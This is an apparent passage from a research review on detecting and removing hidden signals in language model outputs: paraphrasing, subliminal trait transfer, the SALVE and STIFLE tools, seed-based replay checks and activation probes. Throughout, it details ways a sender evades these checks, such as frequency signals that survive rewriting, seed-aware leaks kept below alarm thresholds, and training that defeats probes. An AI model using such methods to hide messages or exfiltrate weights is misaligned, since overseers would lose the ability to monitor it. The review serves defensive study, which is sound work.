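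The auditor still needs a reference to compare the model's answers against. Bun and colleagues also consider the case in which both distributions are known only through samples, which covers comparing a model's answers with and without the suspected secret in its context. With a million rules, about 7,000 answers of each kind would be enough. If the auditor found no significant difference, it could rule out, with 95% confidence, that the secret had changed the frequency of any listed feature by ten percentage points or more on the prompts it tested.

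## Whether rewriting or filtering removes the signal

A developer can disrupt a signal without finding it. One way is to have a second, trusted model rewrite every output before a person or another model reads it. Another is to filter out any outputs that look suspicious. How well rewriting works depends on whether the sender put the signal in the wording or in the meaning.

### What a paraphrase changes

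Paraphrasing is meant to keep a text's meaning, but it replaces words and rearranges sentences, which damages keyed codes that depend on exact tokens. In many of these codes, one changed word can spoil the decoding of everything after it, because the receiver can no longer reproduce the sender's probabilities.

A signal carried by how often a model expresses each meaning survives paraphrasing. Suppose 1,000 travellers ask a model to choose between two equally good hotels, A and B. The model recommends A in 60% of its answers to send a 1 and in 40% to send a 0. The paraphraser may change every sentence, but an answer that recommended A still recommends A. The receiver counts about 600 or about 400 recommendations for A, with a typical sampling error of 15, and will almost never confuse the two. Occasional mistakes by the paraphraser hardly matter. If it swapped the hotels in 1% of answers,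 the 60% share would fall to 59.8%. It would have to swap them in half of the answers to remove the signal.

A keyed code can also carry information in the meaning of the text. With a secret random list, as in the fair-coin scheme, each recommendation can carry one bit, and a faithful paraphrase preserves all of these bits.

### An early measurement

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) measured how much hidden information remains after paraphrasing. An encoder hid a random string of bits in its answer to a question. GPT-3.5-Turbo then paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. The questions came from a set of general instructions and a set of maths problems.

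Two of the encoders used watermarks. The others prompted a model to hide the bits in an invented acronym, in a stated age, in one of 16 opening sentences or in any way it could devise. Roger and Greenblatt let the encoders use ordinary code as well as language models, so that the schemes would be at least as good as any that a model of the time could carry out alone.

They counted how often the decoder recovered the whole string. If a string has n bits and arrives intact a fraction f of the time, their estimate of the capacity is

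C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

A 30-bit string that arrives intact one time in ten therefore counts as about 2.5 bits. The formula underestimates the capacity because it treats a partly correct string as a complete failure, but two other estimation methods gave similar results.

Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. More than 1 bit survived only with the acronym scheme and the scheme the model devised itself, which also lowered answer quality the most. The paraphraser worked better when it could see the question and was told to keep only what was relevant to it, because it could then drop additions such as a stated age.

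The loss in quality depended on the task. For the maths problems, paraphrased GPT-4 answers kept almost all of their advantage over GPT-3.5's own answers. For the general instructions, paraphrasing lowered the score by 8%.

Three bits per kilobyte is a low rate, but it is enough to send a 128-bit encryption key in about 43 kilobytes of text, or roughly 7,000 words. The hotel signal also fits within the limit, because a choice between two hotels carries at most 1 bit per answer. The result is good evidence that paraphrasing slows simple codes within a single answer, but not that it stops a frequency signal spread over many answers.

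Roger and Greenblatt point out that when a model illustrates an idea with an example, its choice of example can carry information, and a weaker paraphraser may leave that information in place because it can't think of another example that works as well. They suggest penalising answers that don't use a standard example, such as the first one in the relevant Wikipedia article.

### Codes that tolerate edits

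A sender can also prepare for damage by using an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the receiver can recover the message even if some hidden bits are wrong. Suppose the rewriting flips each hidden bit independently with probability p. Each hidden bit can then carry 1 − H(p) bits of message, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p:

| Hidden bits flipped | Message carried per hidden bit | Hidden bits needed per message bit |
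|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Real paraphrasing hinders the sender more than this, because it adds and removes words, and the receiver can lose track of which hidden bit is which. But a patient sender can still get a message through unless the rewriting destroys nearly all the information in the wording. Anwar and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, of schemes that resist paraphrasing.

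### What later studies found in rewritten text

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of five chat models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote an answer. The classifiers were right about 97% of the time on the original answers, 91% after another model had paraphrased them and 58% after it had summarized them in one paragraph, compared with 20% for guessing. With the original words in random order, accuracy was still 89%, so word frequencies alone hold much of the evidence of a text's origin.

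Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, separated the evidence by type for eight models, where guessing gives 12.5%:

| Evidence used | Original text | Fully paraphrased | Paraphrased, then stripped of formatting and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and punctuation habits | 52% | 48% | 23% |
| Words and letter sequences | 80% | 68% | 54% |
| Meaning, from a text-embedding model | 66% | 58% | 42% |
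| All types, including grammar and vocabulary statistics | 81% | 72% | 56% |

The stripping step also removed capital letters and trimmed words from the beginning and end of each answer.

These traces are habits rather than messages that a sender chose, and telling whole models apart is easier than noticing a small shift in one model's behaviour. But each figure is for a single answer, and the evidence would accumulate over a log of thousands of answers. Paraphrasing doesn't return a model's outputs to a neutral distribution.

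This also weakens paraphrasing as a test for hidden content. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic has checked for codes in a model's written reasoning by paraphrasing it, then fine-tuning one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrase. If the first copy performs better, the original may have contained something hidden. But the copies will perform equally well if a code survives paraphrasing or if the base model can't learn it from the examples, so the test would miss it. The first copy could also perform better only because the paraphraser dropped a useful step.

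Anwar and colleagues tried using a paraphraser to expose a code rather than remove it. They trained a small model to rewrite the reasoning of the coin-flip model with the larger set of codewords. The goal was to make the reasoning as useful to an outsider as to the original model, with a penalty if the original model's answer changed. The rewritten reasoning was almost as useful to the outsider as to the original model. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the answer and do well at the task didn't achieve this. The method needs a task with known answers and a receiver that the developer can test.

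### The paraphraser's own frequencies

A paraphraser can also add its own patterns to a text. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave models essays that people had written in 2021 and found that the models significantly changed the meaning, even when asked to correct only the grammar. Such changes can shift different texts in the same direction. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers were more likely to judge that a text's author was older and had stronger moral concerns after a language model had rewritten the text.

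A model trained on rewritten text can acquire a trait from the model that rewrote it. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested this with GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They used a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loved a particular animal, then had it write many paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes and software updates. They kept only paraphrases that another model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness and that contained no words associated with the animal. The student trained on 10,000 of these and then answered 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

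The table compares these students with students of a teacher that had no system prompt:

| Animal | Increase in preference (percentage points) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | Yes |
| Eagle | 11.1 | Yes |
| Owl | 3.6 | No |
| Elephant | 2.6 | Yes |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Yes |

Only two of the five traits, the preferences for dolphins and eagles, transferred strongly. The researchers repeated the experiment for these two with sentences that insulted the animal, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points and its preference for eagles by 12.8. When a teacher without the system prompt paraphrased the same insults, the student's preference didn't change significantly.

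The researchers supplied the sentences, so the trait must have come from how the teacher reworded them. Slight changes in meaning could have conveyed some of it, since no human judges checked the paraphrases. But a second model rechecked the paraphrases for the dolphin and eagle experiments and rejected only 1% to 2% of them.

Summaries can pass on a trait too. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), the teacher, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a favourite animal, summarised news stories. Students trained on the summaries named the whale almost every time when that was the teacher's favourite, but a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all.

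The choice of paraphraser matters as much as the decision to paraphrase. If the suspect model, or a copy with the same instructions, rewrites the text, it can add its own frequencies again. A paraphraser with a different base model is safer against transfer through number lists, which depends on a shared base, but it doesn't fully solve the problem for ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a different model rewrote every training example, and the hidden preference weakened in seven of eight cases but didn't disappear.

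### Recovering a hidden trait from the data

Filtering has a limit that paraphrasing doesn't, because a filter checks each example separately and no single recommendation of hotel A is suspicious. A filter can also create a frequency signal through what it discards, as happened with the selected preference datasets. Two tools from 2026 instead search for a pattern across the whole dataset, and the developer doesn't need to know the trait in advance to use either one.

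The first is SALVE, from September 2026, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces. It tries to reconstruct the instruction that gave the teacher its trait. Suppose a teacher with system prompt s* writes the data. The average loss of an untrained copy with some other prompt s, which measures how badly it predicts the data, is

loss(s) = entropy of the teacher's outputs + D(P_s*‖P_s)

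The KL divergence D is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt, so in theory no other prompt predicts the data better. Searching every possible text is impossible, so SALVE starts with a "soft prompt", a set of 128 adjustable vectors that stand in for words. It tunes these vectors to fit the data while leaving the model's weights unchanged, then prompts the model to write out its system prompt. Because the output is often generic, SALVE builds the answer one sentence at a time, trying 64 continuations in each round and keeping the four that best predict a sample of the data.

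SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number lists generated by teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of those prompts named the right animal. LARGO, an earlier method, succeeded 17 times. Both methods ask the model to put a soft prompt into words. Seven methods without that step never named the right animal, so most of SALVE's success comes from that step and not from its new search.

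SALVE also recovered the trait from data that hadn't changed a student's behaviour under the usual training. Students that had barely responded began to show the trait when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the system prompt or trained only the vectors that represent input tokens. So a developer who trains one student and sees no change can't conclude that the data is clean.

The researchers also tested preference data selected to make models flatter users or behave maliciously. For almost all five student models, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt that usually let another model guess the trait. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen data almost never led to a correct guess.

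SALVE detects a trait but doesn't remove it. Its prompts can contain invented details (one about flattery also mentioned carbohydrates), and a single prompt may describe only the most prominent effect. The researchers tested it only on datasets they had built to contain a trait. It would probably be less useful against an arbitrary message, since a random password isn't a behaviour that a short instruction describes, and no single prompt fits the whole log if the code changes from block to block.

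### Removing a trait from the weights

The other tool, STIFLE, published by Egan and colleagues in October 2026, examines how training changes a student's weights. The suspect teacher writes datasets for several tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each. If the teacher has a trait, that trait should change every copy's weights in roughly the same way, while the changes needed for the tasks should vary.

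Let Δ_j be the change in weights from dataset j, Δ̄ the average of these changes and S their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along the direction of a useful skill. The plain average is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so it points mostly along the skill direction. Dividing each average by the variance along that direction, which is what S⁻¹ does when the two directions vary independently, gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill. The developer can then subtract the part of a student's weight change that lies along û.

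Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, including number lists, code, lists of names and news summaries. For each task, they computed û from the other nine and used it to correct the student trained on that task. They report that the correction removed the animal preference in every case without harming task performance, which they could measure for every task except code.

The method can also reveal an unknown trait. When the researchers changed the weights along û by several times the normal amount, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. The developer needs this step because STIFLE always returns some direction, even when there is no trait. Knowing the trait also lets the developer test how much to subtract, which matters because subtracting too much brought the preference back and damaged performance.

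STIFLE can fail if a trait affects the tasks unevenly or is necessary for doing them well. Egan and colleagues argue that an uneven trait is less dangerous because students won't acquire it reliably. That is reasonable for accidental transfer but less so for a deliberate sender, which might need to reach only one student through one dataset. A message confined to that dataset would look like part of the task, and the averaging would hide it. The experiments used only animal preferences, one 7-billion-parameter model and low-rank training, and the teacher had the same system prompt for every task. Egan and colleagues did not test traits that appear only under certain conditions, which they leave for future work.

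### Fixing the frequencies directly

The most direct way to remove a frequency signal is to take control of how often each output appears. In the hotel example, a trusted program could have the model write a recommendation for each hotel, then pick at random which one the traveller sees. Because the random pick doesn't depend on the model, the choice of hotel carries no information. The wording still might, so the program would also need a paraphraser.

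Rebalancing the log afterwards takes less work but is easier to get wrong. Correcting the overall share changes nothing if the 60% and 40% blocks already average out to an even split. The program has to balance each block, but unlike the sender, it may not know where the blocks begin. Discarding surplus answers can also move the signal into the number of answers left, because reducing a 60% block to an even split removes a fifth of its answers, while an 80% block loses three fifths. To prevent this, the program would have to replace the discarded answers with new ones.

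Even exact quotas don't remove a signal in the order of the answers. If 1,000 answers recommend each of two hotels 500 times, there are about 2⁹⁹⁵ ways to order them, so a sender that controls every answer could send up to about 995 bits. Choosing each answer by a fresh coin toss prevents this.

Randomising the choice does little harm when the hotels are equally good, but much more when the choice matters. Suppose hotel A is better for 70% of travellers, hotel B is better for the rest, and the model always picks the right one for each traveller. A weighted coin that picks A 70% of the time preserves the overall frequency, but matches travellers to the right hotel only 58% of the time. The program should therefore randomise only between options that are equally good for that particular traveller, and it can't rely on the suspect model to identify them.

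Always choosing a standard option, as Roger and Greenblatt suggest doing for examples, would also remove the signal, without any randomness. Every traveller with no reason to prefer one of two hotels would then get the same recommendation. That wouldn't harm any one traveller, but the other hotel would get none of these guests. Choices that don't matter are harder to identify in technical work. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of two successive function calls in a program, whose order may or may not affect the result. A weaker model that can't tell whether the order matters has to either risk breaking the program by changing it or leave it, and any information in it, as it is.

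## Whether fixing the random numbers closes the channel

A trusted coin toss between two equally good hotels removes any signal from that choice, but someone first has to know that the hotels are equally good. A developer can avoid that judgement by fixing the random numbers and leaving the model's probabilities unchanged. If a trusted party sets the seed for every call in advance, each call has only one correct sequence of tokens, and anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can check the output against it.

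### The danger of choice

Cryptographers arrived at this remedy through a similar problem. In *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) considered what they called algorithm-substitution attacks, in which someone secretly replaces encryption software with a version that leaks the user's key. The replacement has to produce messages that decrypt normally, or users would notice.

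Many encryption schemes attach a random number, often 128 bits long, to each encrypted message. The replacement program can put an encrypted copy of the user's key there instead. The attacker can decrypt this copy, but to everyone else it looks as random as the number it replaced. Bellare and colleagues showed that randomised schemes are generally open to such attacks if they keep no record of earlier messages. Their defence is a scheme in which each message, key and position in the sequence allows only one encrypted version that decrypts correctly, so the replacement program has no alternatives to choose from.

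Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2017), in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective*, proved that these attacks are a form of steganography. An undetectable and reliable attack on an encryption scheme exists exactly when there is a secure and reliable way to hide messages in the scheme's outputs. They extended the result to any algorithm that uses random numbers. Someone can alter such an algorithm undetectably if its outputs have enough min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely output.

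One general way to hide a message is to run the original algorithm repeatedly until a keyed function of its output matches the next part of the message. Hiding one bit takes two attempts on average, and hiding ten bits takes about 1,000. Berndt and Liśkiewicz proved a similar limit for any attack that works without knowledge of the algorithm's internals. The number of bits such an attack can hide in one output grows at most with the logarithm of the key length. This limit does not apply to a sampler with access to the model's probabilities.

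If the algorithm is deterministic, an auditor can detect any attack by supplying the inputs, computing the correct output and comparing it with the actual output. The auditor must know every input, including the seed, and the check covers only the output itself. Bellare and colleagues excluded leaks through timing, such as a program that varies the delays between its messages.

Their defence also assumes that the altered program never produces an invalid message. Berndt and Liśkiewicz note that other researchers have criticised this assumption. A program that misbehaved on only one rare input might never be noticed. Similarly, a sampler could follow its seed on all but a few prompts, and an auditor would catch it only by checking the calls with those prompts.

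### Replaying a coin toss

In replay verification, an auditor reruns a prompt with the same model and seed to check whether the served tokens are the ones the sampler should have chosen. The sender must not be able to choose the seed after seeing the prompt. Otherwise it could try seeds until it got the answer it wanted, and that answer would pass the check.

With the Gumbel-max trick at temperature 1, the sampler picks the token with the largest value of

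ln p_i + g_i, where g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

Here p_i is the token's probability and u_i is a number between 0 and 1 that the sampler derives from the seed. For the coin with 70% heads, ln p is −0.357 for heads and −1.204 for tails. Three tosses might go as follows:

| Toss | Noise for heads | Noise for tails | Total for heads | Total for tails | Correct answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
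| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.143 | −1.004 | Heads | 1.147 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 1.40 | −0.857 | 0.196 | Tails | 1.053 |
| 3 | −0.19 | 0.67 | −0.547 | −0.534 | Tails | 0.013 |

To output heads on the second toss, a sampler has to ignore a margin of 1.053 in favor of tails, and the replay will show a mismatch. To raise the share of heads from 70% to 80%, it has to turn a third of the tails into heads, which produces about ten mismatches in a block of 100 tosses. The auditor can see these mismatches directly and no longer needs to infer a bias from the counts of heads and tails.

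Replay also exposes keyed signals that leave the frequencies at their baseline. Suppose the sampler takes its answers from a secret list with exactly 70% heads. The counts look normal, but the answers differ from the correct ones 42% of the time.

For longer texts, the auditor can run the prompt and the served answer through the model in one pass instead of generating the answer again. This pass gives the probabilities at every position, from which the auditor recomputes each winner. A mismatch doesn't affect later positions, because the model's input is always the text the server sent. Karvonen and colleagues say this pass is three to five times as fast as ordinary generation. A cryptographic proof of correct computation would make the rerun unnecessary, but one system they cite takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

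### Why replays do not match exactly

The main practical difficulty is that computers round the results of arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. If rounding raised the total for heads by 0.02, the third toss would come up heads even though nobody had tampered with anything.

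Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers over 1,000 runs of one prompt, even though it always chose its most likely token. Whole answers diverge easily because one changed token alters everything that follows. Checking the tokens position by position avoids this problem. With a shared seed, Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched, and the rest typically had only two or three alternatives.

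Their method, DiFR (for "divergence from reference"), therefore measures how badly each token fails the check. The score is the margin by which the auditor's winner beats the served token, up to a fixed maximum. It is zero when the tokens match, about 0.01 for an accidental mismatch on the third toss and about 1.05 for a forced heads on the second. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with that of servers known to be honest.

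DiFR distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and detected a wrong seed about as easily. The test most like a hidden signal was a simulated fault that made the sampler ignore the model's probabilities on 1% of tokens and choose at random from the top two or the top 32. DiFR detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score couldn't distinguish the two-token version from the normal variation between different types of chip. Giving more weight to rare, large margins solved this.

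The seed also makes the check harder to fool. Karvonen and colleagues ran models at reduced precision and adjusted their temperature until the average log-probability of their tokens matched the original model's. A test based on that average did little better than chance, while DiFR still worked well.

A developer can remove much of the noise with software whose results don't depend on how many requests the server handles at once. On a single type of chip, the auditor can then require an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because many providers mix chips and software.

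### How much can still leak

Numerical noise lets a tampered sampler hide some information in its choice of tokens. Rinberg and colleagues calculated how much an attacker who controls the server could hide when smuggling out the model's weights in ordinary answers. If the auditor would accept any token in a set A_t at position t, the attacker can convey at most log₂|A_t| bits there, which is 0 bits for one acceptable token and 1 bit for two. In their experiments, noise left the next token undetermined at only about 2% of positions. If each of those positions had two acceptable tokens, the attacker could convey about 0.02 bits per token.

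The estimate assumes that the sender can't search for continuations with unusually many of these positions. Rinberg and colleagues suggest setting a minimum speed at which the server must produce tokens, which leaves little time for a search. An attacker might also find prompts that create more of these positions.

The auditor sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if it is a plausible result of the seed. An implausible token is suspicious if it is among the model's most likely tokens, and dangerous otherwise. The auditor checks likelihood as well because the seed-based score is imperfect. For the 30-billion-parameter model, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens received the worst possible score.

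Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models on 500 chat prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information that could leak to less than 0.5%, which would slow an attacker more than 200-fold. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

The paper gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, in the abstract, but 10⁻²%, or 0.01%, in the list of contributions. For 500-token answers, the first rate would mean up to five false positives per answer on average, and the second would mean one false positive in every 20 answers.

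The 200-fold slowdown also applies to an attacker who could otherwise fill all the server's traffic with stolen data, sending about 17 bits per token by choosing freely among 100,000 tokens. Replay slows a sender that keeps its text plausible by a much smaller factor, because the entropy of the text, about 1.15 bits per token for Llama 2, already limits how much it can send.

The remaining leak is too slow to matter much for a terabyte of weights, but it is a serious concern for short messages. At 0.02 bits per token, sending a 128-bit encryption key takes 6,400 tokens, or perhaps a dozen long answers.

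An auditor who replays only some of the calls can also miss short messages. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a random sample that the sender can't predict, which works well against a leak that continues for weeks. But if the sampler ignores the seed, a key can fit into one long paragraph, and an auditor who replays 1% of answers has a 99% chance of not checking that paragraph. The operator could hold back every answer until it passes the check, which Rinberg and colleagues mention as an option, but this requires replaying all of them.

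They also suggest changing the sampler so that it settles near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This would remove most of the sender's remaining choices, but the server and the auditor could still disagree about whether two tokens were close enough to count as a near-tie.

All of this assumes that the auditor's server is secure, that nobody can alter the log of prompts, answers and seeds, and that the sender has no other way to send information, such as through timing.

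### Adding up evidence across answers

A patient sender could leave too little evidence in any one answer to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, designed a test that combines the evidence from successive answers. It uses a running score, like the one for online watermark detection, and the auditor can check the score after every answer.

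Between 41% and 87% of ordinary answers contained a mismatch, depending on the model, so checking only for the presence of a mismatch would be almost useless. The size of the margin is more informative. Roughly 10% to 40% of ordinary tokens mismatched when the two leading tokens were nearly tied, but fewer than 0.1% did at the widest margins. The test therefore records whether an answer contains a mismatch at or above each of seven margin thresholds.

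Suppose that at most 10% of ordinary answers contain a mismatch above some threshold. The score starts at 1. At the highest stake the test allows, each answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and each answer without one halves it. For ordinary answers the average factor is at most

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the score has no upward trend. If a sender raises the share of these answers to 50%, the score typically reaches 200 after about ten answers. The test averages the scores for all seven thresholds and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%, including an allowance for errors in estimating the ordinary rates.

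Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test against senders that did not know the seed and senders that did. A sender that knows the seed can limit its changes to near-ties, where honest servers also produce mismatches. The table shows the results for its slowest and fastest leaks:

| Model | Ordinary tokens that mismatch | Median answers before alarm, seed unknown | Alarm within 250 answers, seed known, slowest leak | Alarm within 250 answers, seed known, fastest leak |
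|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 5.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The test detected every sender that did not know the seed and raised no false alarms on ordinary answers. The results for senders that knew the seed depended on how noisy the model was. The fastest leak from Qwen3-30B-A3B carried 0.03 bits per token and went undetected for all 250 answers. At about 280 tokens per answer, this is about 2,100 bits, enough for 16 encryption keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that limiting leaks to such rates could slow the theft of weights enough to matter but would not protect small secrets.

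It therefore matters greatly who knows the seed, and an attacker who controls the whole server probably would. Keeping it from them requires a separate design, such as a sampler isolated from the rest of the server.

The absence of false alarms is limited evidence because the streams were not independent. For each model and setting, the researchers made 1,000 streams by resampling the same 250 recorded answers. The 1% guarantee also holds only while the prompts, hardware and software resemble those used to calibrate the test, so a change in what users ask could break it.

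For comparison, the researchers applied the three-class rule of Rinberg and colleagues and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. This test missed every sender that did not know the seed, because those senders substituted tokens that were among the model's most likely. It also raised an alarm on almost every ordinary stream. Rinberg and colleagues let operators decide how to combine the results for individual tokens, so this was only one way to use their rule.

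The comparison helps resolve the inconsistency in the false-positive rate. In one set of ordinary streams from Llama-3.2-3B, 98.4% raised an alarm. This implies that about four of the 250 recorded answers contained a dangerous token, and that such tokens made up roughly 0.01% of all tokens. At a rate of 1%, most answers would have contained one. The lower figure is therefore more plausible, although this model was smaller than the one behind the main result.

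### When the signal is in the weights

Replay misses a signal that comes from the model's own weights, as do the tests that compare samples with a trusted copy of the model. Suppose the sampler outputs heads when its random number is below 0.7. If the weights raise the probability of heads to 0.8 whenever the context contains some secret, numbers between 0.7 and 0.8 will also give heads. The auditor's copy raises the probability too, so every toss matches and the signal gets through. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme offers no defence when a model reveals its weights as intended behaviour.

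The same is true of subliminal learning. The number lists from a teacher prompted to love owls are genuine samples from that teacher, so a replay with the same system prompt would confirm them. Removing the randomness wouldn't help either, since the preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token.

A fixed seed makes it easier for an auditor to test for a suspected secret by comparing answers with and without the secret in the context. If both calls in each pair use the same seed and the sampler just described, a shift from 70% to 80% heads changes the answer in one pair out of ten, so an auditor who runs 30 pairs has a 96% chance of seeing at least one change. With independent random numbers, the auditor would need about 290 answers with the secret and 290 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

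### Looking inside the model

An auditor who has the model's weights can also examine its activations. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, studied models fine-tuned to take a four-letter secret from the prompt and hide it in fluent answers. They argue that output statistics are poor evidence of this hiding, because ordinary fine-tuning can shift them just as much.

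They instead trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict something from a model's activations. One set of probes predicted each bit of the encoded secret. At the final layer, these probes were right 95% to 100% of the time in most of the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% in the original models. This comparison is essential because the secret is in the prompt, so any model may represent it to some extent.

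Those probes require the auditor to know the code, but another is meant to reconstruct the model's representation of the secret letters without it. The researchers scored this probe by cosine similarity, where 1 means the reconstruction points in exactly the right direction. In one test, they scrambled the code so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. The score for Llama-8B was still 0.46 after low-rank fine-tuning and 0.52 after full fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the original model. For Ministral-8B, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.50 after low-rank fine-tuning but was only 0.24 after full fine-tuning, so the probe failed to detect the secret in that model.

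Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, tested a linear probe and a small neural network on five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They set the alarm threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on the original models and flagged a model only if its score exceeded the threshold at every layer they examined. At least one probe flagged each of the five models, though the linear probe missed Qwen3-14B and the neural network missed Llama 3.1 8B.

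Both probes then missed all five models after further training designed to evade detection, though the models could still transmit the whole secret in 58% to 79% of answers. When the researchers used test prompts that kept the sentence structure fixed and varied only the topic words, both probes flagged all five models again. A negative probe result on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden channel.

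The probes also need examples in which the auditor knows the secret, so the auditor has to guess what kind of information the model might leak. They need to be able to compare the model with an original that lacks the signal, and that original may not exist if the signal arose during the model's main training. The models in both studies hid about one bit in every token of a 32-token answer. Shifting a coin from 70% to 80% heads requires only a slight change in the model's activations, and neither study tested whether probes could detect a signal that weak.
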